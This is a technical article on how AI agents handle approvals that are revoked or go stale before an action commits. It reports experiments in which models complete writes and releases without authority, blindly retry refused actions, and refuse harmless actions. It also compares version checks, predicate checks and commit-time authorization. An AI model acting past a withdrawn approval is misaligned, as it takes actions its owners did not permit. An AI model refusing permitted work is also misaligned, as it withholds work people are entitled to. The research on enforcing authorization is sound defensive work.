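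Each model faced 36 such changes under each of three conditions. The agent either received no signal, received a factual notice with the result of its preparation, or had a status tool it could call at any time. The table shows how many runs ended with the agent completing the task without authority. The services did not check authority in these runs, so only the agent could prevent this.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
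|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused 107 of its 288 runs across the whole study, under a cybersecurity category that also covers harmless security work. Ninety of the refusals came before any change could occur, so they were not responses to a lost approval. But the API refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs are not a random sample.

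Notices worked very well for GPT, Sonnet and Fable. To isolate their effect, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs in which a model had responded identically up to the change and the notice came before any write. Among these pairs, unauthorized completions fell from 29 to 0 for Sonnet, from 17 to 0 for GPT and from 15 to 0 for Fable. Gemma's fell from 32 to 8 and Qwen's from 14 to 3. Outside these pairs, Qwen often sent the write together with the preparation request, before any notice could arrive. This happened in 12 of its 15 unauthorized completions in the runs with notices.

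The status tool mainly helped GPT, which called it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. GPT's unauthorized completions dropped almost to zero. Sonnet obeyed every notice it received in time, but it checked the status in only a third of its runs and went ahead without authority in 22. How reliably a model obeys notices is therefore a poor guide to how often it will check for changes itself.

An agent without a signal could have discovered 14 of the 36 changes, such as a new version of the record, with the ordinary reading tools. In the other 22, the owner withdrew the approval or cancelled the branch of work the action belonged to, and none of these tools showed that. The next table splits the "no signal" results into these two groups. Its last column is the total minus Santos-Grueiro's count for the discoverable changes.

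| Model | Unauthorized completions when the agent could have read the change | When it had no way to see the change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 of 14 | 15 of 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 of 14 | 21 of 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 14 | 17 of 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 of 14 | 21 of 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

All five models missed more than half of the readable changes, which a more careful agent could have caught. Better instructions or training might reduce these failures. Results for hidden changes are almost no evidence of how careful a model was. The approval was gone, so every run that finished the task was unauthorized by design. The agent could have avoided this only by stopping for no apparent reason. To prevent failures of this kind, the owner has to make the change visible or the service has to check for it.

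### Finished work without authority

The quality of an agent's work may not show that it has lost an approval. Santos-Grueiro also had agents fix two old bugs in Requests, a Python library. The agents used OpenHands, one of the frameworks that run confirmed actions without rechecking. They edited the code, tested it and published it through a release service. In some runs, after the agent had read the approval for the production release, the owner silently revoked it.

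GPT, Fable and Sonnet each attempted four such releases. When the release service checked only the code and the state of the target, it accepted all 12. When it also checked the grant in the same step as the publication, it accepted none of the 12 in a matching set of runs. It still accepted all 12 releases whose approval was still valid. After a refusal, most of the agents published to a staging area for which they had separate permission.

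The 12 unauthorized releases follow from the design, since no other part of the system checked the grant. In the protected runs with a silent revocation, none of the three models checked the approval's status before trying to publish, although the release instructions included a command for doing so. The code passed its tests in every case, including the unauthorized releases. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of 32 runs, so their results are weak evidence of how they handle a revoked approval.

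Standard benchmarks can miss actions that an agent takes after permission is withdrawn. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated retail customers, and a scorer compares the final database with the correct one. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks, a change of address, a return and a cancellation, and added a permission that the account owner could withdraw. When the withdrawal came immediately before the agent's first change to the database, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet went ahead in all three tasks, and Qwen in one. The official scorer gave full credit to all 13 unauthorized changes. When the withdrawal appeared in the answer to a status query, every model that made the query did not go ahead.

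τ-bench was not designed to check for a permission that Santos-Grueiro added later. But a developer who uses such scores to select or train agents rewards authorized and unauthorized completions equally.

### Warnings that stop harmless work

Another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments shows a possible drawback of sending notices whenever anything looks out of date, as a company might if notices work. Each model saw a pending action with a validation result and had to commit or abort without checking again. The 54 synthetic tasks covered browsers, tools and teams of agents. Each task ran once without a problem and four times with a change, and the validation result flagged nearly every changed case as invalid.

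Qwen committed 207 of the 215 flagged actions. The other four models together committed 12, although Fable's provider again refused many of its runs. But three of these four also rejected many of the 54 harmless actions, which had no flag. Sonnet committed 22 of them, Gemma 25 and GPT none. Fable committed 26 of the 33 that its provider allowed it to answer.

GPT's stated reason for refusing was that it needed to validate the action again, which the experiment didn't permit. This restriction probably explains much of its caution. In the service study, where the models could reread records, GPT completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed. A notice is therefore likely to prevent less useful work if the agent can check whether the problem affects its action.

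### After the last look

A notification also has to arrive in time for the model to use it. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark in which events happen while the agent works, adds notifications to the agent's context at the start of each step. Its settings determine which kinds of events can trigger a notification, and at the lowest level only user messages can. If a notification arrives while the model is writing a tool call, the model can't read it until the next step, and by then the runtime may have carried out the call.

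In the invented release example, suppose the manager withdraws the approval at 13:10:06, a second after the runtime sends the publishing request and a second before the registry makes the release public. Even an instant notice would reach the agent too late to change the request. Chen and Wang call such an action invalidated, because it was correct when the decision became final but wrong when the application received it. Observing more before the decision would not have helped, because the manager had not yet withdrawn the approval.

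The time between an agent's last look and its action can also be much longer than two seconds. In LangChain's approval flow, the model gets no turn between when it requests a write and when the write runs, however long the person takes to approve it.

An earlier notice would have let the agent stop or look for a permitted alternative. Once the release is public, a notice can still prompt the agent to report it or ask someone to take it down. At 13:10:06, the registry is the only component that can still withhold the release, and it will only if its own check covers the manager's withdrawal.

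## Is it enough to check that nothing has changed since the agent looked?

At the commit point, a service such as the package registry can simply compare the record's current version number with the one the agent saw, and refuse the write if the number has changed. Databases and web services have offered this version check for decades, and it adds very little overhead. But it refuses many actions that are still safe, and it misses changes to facts stored elsewhere.

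### Work first, check at the end

Version checks come from optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed as an alternative to locks. A lock makes other users wait in case of a conflict, although most of the time there may be none. Under the optimistic method, nobody waits, and each transaction has three phases:

1. In the read phase, the transaction reads what it needs and makes its changes on private copies.
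2. In the validation phase, the database compares the records that the transaction read with those that other transactions have written since it started.
3. If there is no overlap, the write phase turns the private copies into the shared data. Otherwise the database discards them and the transaction starts again.

In the simplest version, the system validates and writes in one atomic step. The method works well when conflicts are rare. Kung and Robinson calculated that two simultaneous insertions into a large index, the structure a database uses to find records quickly, have a less than 0.07% chance of conflicting.

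Agents fit these assumptions less well. Kung and Robinson expected very long read phases to be rare, so their database keeps only the most recent lists of changes. A transaction that outlasts those lists fails validation even if nobody changed its records. A transaction can also fail repeatedly, which they call starvation, and their remedy is to rerun it while blocking all other writes. That is acceptable for a transaction lasting milliseconds, but hardly for an agent's much longer turn.

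Many web services and databases now offer a simpler version of the idea. A web server can send a document with an ETag, a label for the document's current version. To change the document, a client returns the label in a field called If-Match, and the server makes the change only if the label is still current. Fielding, who edited the HTTP specification for these conditional requests, says they are meant to prevent lost updates, in which one client accidentally overwrites another's work. NHS Wales' *Concurrency control*, part of a design standard for health software, requires servers to answer an outdated label with error 412 and a missing one with error 428. Many other servers don't support If-Match and may ignore it. On the HTTP working group's mailing list, Strauss attributes this to the variety of clients and servers on the internet.

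In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, every object has a resourceVersion field. Kubernetes compares the version in an update request with the stored one and rejects the update if they differ, as support.tools' *kubernetes apply client side vs server side* explains. In an ordinary database, a programmer can do the same by adding a condition to the write, such as "only where the version is still 17".

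These everyday forms usually cover less than the original method. Kung and Robinson's validation includes every record the transaction read, while an If-Match label covers only the document the client is about to change. In the release example, a version check on the release record alone would not cover the test result and freeze status that the agent read, or the manager's later approval.

*HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026) proposes a wider version label, which would have to cover everything whose change could make an update unsafe, including the facts behind authorization. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that any individual can submit, and has not been adopted as a standard. A label that covers more facts also changes more often, and the draft requires a new ETag even when only the data's formatting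 changes. A companion draft, *Semantic Validators for HTTP* (Jurkovikj), adds a second label that identifies the state by its meaning, as the server defines it. This label would ignore formatting, but the server would still have to decide what counts as a change before it knows which action a client will request.

### An audit note and a failed validation

Kung and Robinson had already remarked that other methods may be more attractive when the database has information about what the data mean. Zheng and colleagues measured how much this information helps agents. In one of their examples, an agent is trying to promote a snapshot, which means making a saved copy of a dataset the official one. The agent has read that the snapshot is at version 17, has passed validation and has not yet been promoted, and that policy allows the promotion. Then something changes before the promotion takes effect.

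| Change before the promotion | Global check | Version check | Predicate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation now fails (version 18) | Block | Block | Block |
| Someone adds an audit entry (version 18) | Block | Block | Allow |
| A monitoring program writes a note elsewhere (still version 17) | Block | Allow | Allow |

The global check compares a counter that advances with every write in the system, so any write stops the promotion. The version check covers only the snapshot's own record, so the monitoring note doesn't trigger it. But an audit entry and a failed validation both move the record from version 17 to 18, so the version check gives the same result for both.

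As part of the write, the predicate check tests the facts that make the promotion safe and ignores version numbers. Those facts are that the snapshot has passed validation, its data are intact, policy allows the promotion and nobody has already promoted it. Someone has to list them in advance.

### Sixteen operations under each check

Zheng and colleagues built ShiftGuard, a test environment with 16 operations that an infrastructure agent might perform, such as restarting a job, deleting a stored file, granting a role or replacing a compromised credential. Each hazardous change is paired with a harmless one that touches the same kind of record but leaves the action safe.

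The team first collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small language models and kept them fixed so they could test every check on the same proposals. They then implemented the operations in a PostgreSQL database. Afterwards, a separate program read the database's log to determine whether each lasting effect was safe.

In the main database test, a script always proposed the right action for what the agent had seen. A second program made its change at the worst possible moment, between the check and the write wherever such a gap existed. Each method went through 3,520 trials, of which 1,600 had a harmful change, 1,600 had a harmless one and 320 had none.

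| Method | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe writes | Safe completions | Safe completions by the agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Separate check before the write | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Global check | 100% | 0% | 29.0% | 9.1% |
| Version check | 80% | 0% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Predicate check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 54.5% |

The first column of figures shows shares of the 1,600 harmless changes, and the others show shares of all 3,520 trials. The last column is calculated from the published counts and is included because Zheng and colleagues count a trial as safely completed whenever the final state is valid, even if the other program produced that state. This happened in 700 trials with a harmful change, for example when the job the agent wanted to restart was already running. Without those trials, the predicate check let through exactly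 as much safe work as no check, and the version check let through a third as much.

The 80% figure depends on the experiment's design, in which four fifths of the harmless changes advanced the record's version. A version check would block much less on a record that people seldom edit. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the 3,456 model proposals, the checks ranked in the same order, with safe completion at 34.1% for the global check, 41.7% for the version check and 73.3% for the predicate check.

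Speed is hardly a reason to prefer one method over another. The version check took a median of 0.10 milliseconds and the predicate check 0.19. Locking the row took 0.52 milliseconds and raised safe completion to 89.8%, because the other program had to wait for the agent's write to finish. Locking was practical because the agent took the lock only after it had finished reasoning.

### A race that almost never happens, and one that always does

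The separate check in the table reads the record, tests the safety conditions in the application's code and then writes without any condition. A developer can add this check to an agent's runtime without changing the service. It did no better than having no check, because all 1,600 trials with a harmful change forced in before the write ended in an unsafe write, which gives the 45.5%.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the methods under timed load, with changes arriving at random. Up to 16 programs each made about 20 changes a second, while four agents paused for 0.05 or 0.3 seconds between reading and acting. In the worst configuration, 66.0% of attempts to write without a check were unsafe. With the separate check, the highest rate was 0.2%, from one unsafe write among 400 attempts in a single configuration. The check avoids most races because it rereads the record after the pause, leaving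 only a fraction of a millisecond before the write.

The 0.2% measures how often a change from ordinary traffic lands in a very short gap, while the 45.5% reflects how well the check works when a change is forced into that gap. A company worried only about accidents might accept the 0.2% for actions it can easily undo. The 45.5% matters more if an attacker can choose when the change happens, or if delays can lengthen the gap, as they did in the AWS outage. The experiment also used a local database, and a check that has to cross a network leaves a longer gap.

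### The cost of blocking harmless changes

In the timed test with 16 programs and the longer pause, the version check unnecessarily blocked 4.8% of all attempts when harmless changes made up 10% of the traffic, and 45.5% when they made up 70%. At 70%, agents completed 33.5% of attempts safely with the version check, compared with 77.8% with the predicate check. The figure for the global check was only 3.5%, but the experiment's own setup writes also advanced its counter, which probably made it look worse.

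A pause of 0.3 seconds is short for an agent, and every refusal may require another round of reading and reasoning. Suppose a monitoring program updates a record every 30 seconds and the agent needs 45 seconds to read it and prepare an action. With a version check on that record, the agent will never succeed, even though every update is harmless. This is the starvation that Kung and Robinson described.

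People may also respond to needless refusals by removing the check. None of these experiments tested that, but the users who switched off Claude Code's permission prompts suggest the risk is realistic.

### A version number from the model

A version check requires a record of which version the agent saw. Either the runtime records the version number when it delivers the data, or the model writes the number into its proposal. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on the same frozen proposals. When the check used the model's number, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, compared with none when it used the runtime's.

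The failures came from models that wrote the wrong version number. Suppose a model reads version 17 but writes 18. If a failed validation then moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the promotion goes through. Phi-4-mini wrote a version other than the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions were unsafe. Llama-3.2-3B, tested separately, was unsafe in 14.8% of decisions on one set of proposals and in 31.7% when the team collected the proposals again. The Qwen and Gemma models, including two larger ones with 27 and 31 billion parameters, were unsafe in at most 1.1% of decisions.

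The runtime delivered the record and already has the number, so there is no reason to rely on the model to copy it, even though a current commercial model would probably do so correctly almost every time.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A predicate check catches only the changes that its conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues removed the conditions one at a time and tested the remaining ones against harmful changes. Without the policy condition, the check missed every withdrawal of permission. It also missed every one when it read the policy from an outdated cache. Without the condition on the record's status, the check let through actions based on stale readings in 13 of the 16 operations. In the other three, the problem was caught by the condition that nobody has already carried out the action.

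Removing the data integrity test did no harm, because the condition against repeating an action covered the same cases. But when both were removed, unsafe writes followed a quarter of the partly completed operations, and either condition alone would have stopped them. A developer who tests a check by removing one condition at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the integrity test doesn't matter.

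A complete set of checks can also fail if one of them runs before the write instead of as part of it. In one arrangement, the agent's software asked a separate authorization service for permission, then made a conditional write that tested everything else. When the owner withdrew permission between the two steps, the write always went through, making 9.1% of all trials unsafe. Under timed load, the unsafe rate was at most 0.5%. The same problem arises generally when a different service holds the approval.

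Zheng and colleagues then tried five hazards that their original conditions didn't mention, with 20 trials each. The predicate check allowed all of them every time. The version check did better:

| Action | What changed after the agent looked | Version check |
|---|---|---|
| Promote a snapshot | Someone promoted a newer one | Blocked |
| Grant a role | The approval expired | Blocked |
| Replace a credential | Another replacement began | Blocked |
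| Delete a stored file | Another program began to depend on it | Allowed |
| Give a job more workers | The shared quota ran out | Allowed |

A version check can catch a harmful change that nobody anticipated, provided the change touches the record, but it also blocks actions after harmless changes. That extra caution may be worthwhile for an irreversible action on a record that rarely changes, and a service can require both checks at once.

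The expired approval is easier to detect in the experiment than it might be in practice, because a program wrote the expiry into the record, which changed the version number. If an approval lapses because its time is up, no record changes, so a version check won't detect the lapse. The write would need a condition that compares the expiry time with the clock.

The dependency and the quota were in other tables, so changes to them did not update the version of the record the agent wanted to modify. Shared quotas are also hard because several actions that are each permitted can together exceed them.

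### A condition in another table

Zheng and colleagues repaired the file deletion to show what such a case takes. An agent may delete a stored file only if no other program refers to it, and the references are in a separate table. The obvious repair is to add a condition to the deletion: "and only if there is no reference to this file". This worked when the reference was already there before the deletion started. It failed in all 100 trials in which the two overlapped:

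1. A program locks the file's row and adds a reference, but has not yet committed its transaction.
2. The deletion starts. PostgreSQL gives it a view of the database as of that moment, without the new reference. The deletion then waits for the lock.
3. The program commits the reference and releases the lock.
4. The deletion continues, finds no reference in its earlier view and deletes the file.

*Transaction Isolation*, a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, explains this behaviour. At the default isolation level, an update that has waited for another transaction rechecks its condition on the newest version of the row it is about to change, but it doesn't see what that transaction did to other rows. A predicate check on a single row is therefore reliable, but one across two tables may use old data from one of them.

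The repair that worked splits the deletion into two statements within one transaction. The first locks the file's row, and the second looks for references. PostgreSQL takes a new snapshot of the data for each statement, so the second finds any reference committed while the first was waiting. In 100 trials of each kind, this version never deleted a file that was in use. It took a median of 2.31 milliseconds instead of 2.10.

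The repair works only if every program that adds a reference, including any written later, locks the same row first. PostgreSQL also has a stricter setting, Serializable, that detects dependencies of this kind and cancels one of the transactions, which the application then has to retry. It protects only against other transactions in the same database that also use Serializable.

### What agents do after a refusal

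When a check blocks an action, the runtime has to give the agent some explanation. Zheng and colleagues replayed 1,839 harmful changes for four small models, using four kinds of notice, and counted how often the models retried the same action, which would have been unsafe in every case.

| Notice after the block | Tried again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with data from a copy that may lag behind | 48.2% |
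| The version changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A safety condition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| The particular condition that failed, with the value found | 1.6% |

Current data helped some models far more than others. For Qwen3-4B, it cut retries from 26.9% to 1.2%. Llama-3.2-3B still retried in 86.7% of cases when given the current data, but in only 13.3% after a notice that a safety condition had failed. Naming the condition produced a further gain of 3.6 percentage points overall, less than the five points the team had set in advance as meaningful.

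A version check can send only the two weaker notices, because it doesn't test which facts are still true. It also handles careless retries worse than the other checks. If the agent resends the action with the new version number, the numbers match and the write goes through, whether or not it is safe, where a predicate check would refuse again. Jurkovikj therefore requires clients to look at the current state and reconsider the change before retrying, unless the service guarantees that a blind retry is safe.

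Every change in this test was harmful, so the results don't show whether clear notices also discourage retries that would have been fine. Santos-Grueiro's experiment with harmless actions suggests some models may become too cautious when they can't check for themselves.

The models' own confidence could not replace a check. Zheng and colleagues asked each model how sure it was, then measured how well its answers separated safe actions from unsafe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.57, and the two larger models scored 0.49 and 0.53. In the replication, 87% of the proposals fell into the highest of ten confidence bands. These results are unsurprising, because the models couldn't see the changes that made their actions unsafe.

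All the models were open ones that the team ran in compressed form on its own machines, so the retry rates and wrong version numbers are limited evidence about leading commercial models. This matters much less for the comparison of checks, because its main test used scripted proposals.

### Rechecking only the reasons for an action

A predicate check gives its answer at the last moment and can only allow or refuse. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, describe a system called ATR that can respond earlier and in more ways. In their example, an agent proposes an £80 refund for a defective product and waits for approval. The agent may refund up to £100. Any of the following could happen during the wait, and each would change a version number:

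| Change during the wait | ATR's response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and keep the refund |
| The limit falls to £90 | Keep the refund |
| A correction shows that the product isn't defective | Return the task to the agent for a new plan |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block the refund |

Lyu and colleagues call any change of version a version conflict, and also a decision conflict if it removes a reason for the action. To distinguish the two, ATR records the facts the agent read, the conditions that justify the refund, and the links between them. When a fact changes, ATR retests only the conditions linked to it. It tests again just before the refund, then passes the versions it checked to the service, which makes the write only if they are still current. If ATR can't verify a condition that authority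 or safety depends on, it blocks the action.

The evaluation covered refunds, repairs to cloud servers and purchasing, with five kinds of change for each. Aborting on every version change forced a new plan in all 84,000 runs where the original action was still valid. ATR forced no new plans in those runs and released none of the 126,000 actions that had become invalid.

Those large numbers come from repeating the same 15 cases, and none involved a language model. The developers wrote the conditions and used them to define the right answers, so the perfect score shows that the program applies its rules correctly. It doesn't show that developers can write down every condition for a real task, or that a model could do it for them.

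The selective approach is also fast. With 4,093 facts on record, ATR took 9.3 microseconds to find and retest the right conditions, compared with 2.6 milliseconds for retesting everything. Both times are negligible compared with an agent's turn. Avoiding new plans would save much more time, but Lyu and colleagues couldn't measure how much because their experiment didn't include a model.

ATR has the same weakness as the predicate check, because a missing link hides a change just as a missing condition does. When Lyu and colleagues deleted the one critical link in 1%, 5% and 10% of trials, ATR released 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the invalid actions. If a developer isn't sure which facts a decision used, the safe course is to link the decision to every fact it might have used, which means more retesting.

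Another test stored the refund policy separately from the order. ATR confirmed that the policy allowed the refund, but the policy changed before the service acted. The service checked only the order's version, which hadn't changed, and issued the refund in all 100 repetitions. When it also checked the policy's version in the same atomic step, it refused all 100. Lyu and colleagues scripted this sequence, so the counts don't measure how often it happens. The fix also requires a service that can check both records at once, which a payment company issuing refunds for a shop usually can't do.

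## What must be true of an approval at the moment an action takes effect?

In the refund test above, the service checked the order but not the policy. For actions that need someone's permission, Santos-Grueiro proposes a general list of checks called commit-time authorization. It allows the enforcing service to make an effect lasting only if at least one complete and current justification covers that exact effect at the commit point.

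### The parts of a justification

Suppose an agent must change the status of support ticket 42, and the company requires approval for this. A justification for the change can have five parts, which may come from different services.

| Part | In the ticket example | What must hold at the commit point |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Approval 3 | The approval is still in force and names this whole effect |
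| Premises | The ticket is at version 7 | The ticket service's own records still agree |
| Dependencies | The approval process has finished | Every earlier step is complete |
| Binding | The request's identifier, target, operation and a fingerprint of its contents | The request about to run is the approved one |
| Eligible path | None needed here; elsewhere, the branch of work that sends the request | Nobody has cancelled or replaced that branch |

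Every policy must require a grant and a binding. It can omit the other three parts if the action doesn't depend on them.

The binding covers whatever the request contains, such as the target and the arguments. Premises are outside facts on which the approval relied. In OpenClaw's script flaw, for example, the command was part of the binding and the script's contents were a premise. The distinction matters because a developer has to identify and declare each premise. By Santos-Grueiro's count, 14 of the 17 fixes described earlier check something that every such policy must include, and the other three check a premise that someone would have had to declare.

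In the formula for this rule, J is a justification with grant g, premises P, dependencies O, binding b and path e. The exact effect is c, and x is the current state of the world together with c.

Valid(x, J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so J is valid only if all eight conditions hold. The first three concern the evidence itself:

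- Shape: J contains each part that the policy requires, exactly once.
- Trusted: each part comes, with a valid signature, from a service that the policy trusts for that kind of fact.
- Coherent: every part names J as the justification it belongs to.

The remaining five are the conditions in the table, in the same order. An action may have several candidate justifications, for instance from two approvers. If C is the set of candidates, the action has authority when at least one of them is valid:

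Authorized(x, C) = there is a J in C such that Valid(x, J)

One approver can therefore withdraw without blocking the action, provided that the other's approval is valid by itself.

### A revoked approval and an unchanged ticket

In the first worked example, the owner gives approval 3 while the ticket is at version 7. The agent reads both and prepares the change. The owner then revokes the approval, and nobody changes the ticket.

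A version check allows the write because both version numbers are 7. Under the formula, Current(P) and Bound(b, c) are still true, but Live(g, c) is now false. No other candidate exists, so the service refuses the write.

If the approval is still in force but the request targets ticket 99, Bound(b, c) is false and the service also refuses, even though nothing has changed since the approval. The same formula covers both stale approvals and approvals that never matched the action.

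### A permission nobody gave

The second example involves two approvals:

1. The ticket is at version 7, and an owner gives approval 3 for the change.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which moves to version 8.
3. An owner gives approval 4 for the change at version 8.
4. The owner revokes approval 4. Approval 3 remains in force.

Suppose the service checks each part separately. It finds that approval 3 is still in force and that the evidence for approval 4 lists the current version number, 8. Both records are genuine and up to date, so the check passes. But approval 3 was for a change to version 7, and approval 4, the only one for version 8, is no longer in force. Santos-Grueiro calls this mistake evidence pooling.

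| Justification | Is the grant live? | Is the version current? | Do all parts belong together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 with version 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approval 4 with version 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval 3 with version 8 | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the coherence condition rules out the third row. It doesn't block legitimate work. If approval 4 were still in force, the service would reject the mixture but accept approval 4's own justification.

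Any program that gathers current facts from several services could cause pooling by accident, without forging anything. So far, though, pooling appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, and none of the 17 advisories describes it.

The requirement for a single justification has a close forerunner in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), where agents hold leases, permissions limited in time and scope. One live lease must cover all of an action's effects, and an agent cannot combine leases. Commit-time authorization extends this idea to facts held by other services, such as the ticket's version.

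### Repeating the check inside the write

Santos-Grueiro implemented the rule in CommitGate, a monitor in front of the enforcing service. For each service, a developer writes an adapter that fetches signed claims directly from the systems that own the facts. The agent can pass along the identifiers of justifications but cannot create or alter the claims. CommitGate selects the first valid candidate. If none is valid, it reports whether evidence was missing or was complete but failed a condition.

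The approval can still lapse after CommitGate returns its decision, so the enforcing service has to repeat the check in the same atomic step as the effect. Ideally it repeats the whole selection, because if it rechecks only the approval CommitGate chose, it will refuse an authorized action whenever that approval has lapsed but another remains valid.

An approval check doesn't help if the agent can cause the same effect by another route. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) describe a similar design in *Guarded Commits*, in which a trusted adapter checks a recorded approval before an irreversible action and only the adapter may hold the credential for that action. They point out that Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with the user's credentials within reach, so an agent in those products could bypass the adapter. Closing that route depends on how a company deploys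 the agent, and a better approval check can't do it.

### Carrying authority to another service

For approvals held by another service, Santos-Grueiro proposes a single-use reservation, which sets aside authority, rather than money or stock, for one action.

The approval service checks the justification that CommitGate selected. It then issues a reservation that lists the original grant, the policy version, the exact effect, the resource's version, an expiry time and a number that the ticket service will accept only once. The ticket service checks the reservation and marks its number as used in the same transaction as the write, without contacting the approval service again.

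In exchange, a revoked approval can remain usable for a short time. If a reservation lasts for τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the write can happen at most τ + 2ε after the approval service issues the reservation. In a scripted test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired at tick 12, and the owner revoked the approval at tick 11. The ticket service would still accept the reservation at tick 12, but not at tick 13. The same delay can follow if someone cancels the branch of work, because the approval service checks the path only when it issues the reservation.

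In the invented release example, suppose the approval service issues a five-second reservation at 13:10:05. If the manager withdraws the approval at 13:10:06, the registry can still publish at 13:10:07. The company's gain is that any withdrawal before 13:10:05 prevents the release, because the approval service will not issue a reservation for a withdrawn approval.

Other recent work on access control also makes the effect of a revocation depend on the stage an action has reached. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording which version of a grant authorized an operation and checking whether the grant has been revoked. In *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), revoking a grant creates a new version of it and blocks new reservations. If a company needs revocation to take effect immediately, its approval service must be able to cancel existing reservations, or the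 two services must commit together.

### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties of this design in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In the model, CommitGate's selection never mixes parts of different justifications, and every write has a valid justification at the moment it happens. A reservation works only once, only for the effect it names and only within the time limit. The proofs also rule out pooling. If the policy requires a premise, every accepted justification contains a live grant that its owner gave at the resource's current version.

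These results rest on several assumptions:

- Every protected effect goes through the enforcing service, which checks and writes in one indivisible step.
- The policy declares every fact that matters.
- The services that issue claims are honest and never use the same identifier for two justifications.
- The clocks stay within the stated margin.

The proofs include counterexamples showing why the assumptions are needed. For instance, if a service reuses an identifier, a pooled justification can pass as valid.

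The model leaves out crash recovery, policy changes and how long a service must remember the numbers it has already accepted. It also doesn't show that the Python programs match the model, and they differ from it in one respect. In the cross-service trials, the justification contained the ticket version that the agent had seen, but the proof against pooling requires the ticket's version when the owner gave the approval. These versions were always the same in the trials but might differ in practice.

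### With and without the extra monitor

Santos-Grueiro tested enforcement on three small systems: a browser application, a ticket service and a service that a team of agents uses to publish work. Each system had four authorized cases and four unauthorized ones. The unauthorized cases involved a fact that had already changed, a change after the first check, a forged claim and missing evidence. The table shows the totals for the three systems.

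| Defence | Authorized actions completed | Unauthorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Separate recheck of the resource | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Full check inside the enforcing service | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| CommitGate, then the same full check | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The last two rows are equal, so a service that checks all the conditions itself is just as safe without CommitGate. The monitor can still refuse earlier, choose among several approvals and identify the missing piece of evidence. Developers also don't have to rewrite the selection logic for each service, since the same 227-line module worked unchanged in every system where Santos-Grueiro tried it.

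Some services can't check every condition an approval depends on. When an agent publishes code to a Git repository, Git can confirm in one step that the grant and the target still have their expected values. It can't confirm that the parts of the justification belong together, so safety depends on CommitGate for that check. Adding CommitGate can also introduce errors. In one test, an adapter named the wrong effect, and CommitGate blocked a justified write that the service's own check would have allowed.

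A company may not need CommitGate even for the shared logic. Santos-Grueiro wrote the rule as a single policy in the policy engine Cedar, and that policy gave the same answer as CommitGate in all 30 synthetic cases. The surrounding program still had to verify signatures and look up current facts, and the enforcing service would still have to apply the decision atomically.

### When the approval is in another service

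The next trial separated the approval service from the ticket service. The ticket stayed at version 7, and only the approval changed. "Separate recheck" covers two defences that had identical results. One ran in the client, and the other ran on a write that was prepared but not yet applied.

| What happens to the approval | No check | Version check | Separate recheck | CommitGate with a reservation |
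|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Authorized write | Authorized write | Authorized write | Authorized write |
| It lapses before the last check | Unauthorized write | Unauthorized write | Refused | Refused |
| It lapses after the last check | Unauthorized write | Unauthorized write | Unauthorized write | Refused |
| It lapses, but another approval is valid | Authorized write | Authorized write | Authorized write | Authorized write |

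Five models each prepared the request three times for every combination, making 300 requests, and the outcome never varied within a combination. But the models only copied out a prepared action before the approval changed, so the 300 requests repeat a few fixed tests. The approval also changed before the approval service issued a reservation in every case. Only the scripted test with ticks covered a revocation during a reservation's lifetime.

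### Approvals in LangChain

The LangChain trials are closer to ordinary practice because many developers already use the framework. LangChain saves the agent's state while a person decides, and approving the call then runs the tool with its original arguments. Santos-Grueiro left the approval component unchanged and added a check before the tool runs. The ticket service checked again in the same transaction as the write.

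Five models worked on ticket tasks in 25 runs without the added check. In each run, an owner was due to change a relevant fact while a write awaited approval. The runs reached that point 23 times, with 28 writes pending, and LangChain carried out all 28 without authority. In the matching runs with the check, all 28 were refused.

Both results follow from the design, since unprotected LangChain doesn't reread anything after the approval. The models' behavior after a refusal is more informative. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet reread the ticket in all 20 of their protected runs, then made 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones. A refusal usually delayed the work but didn't end it, at least for these short tasks.

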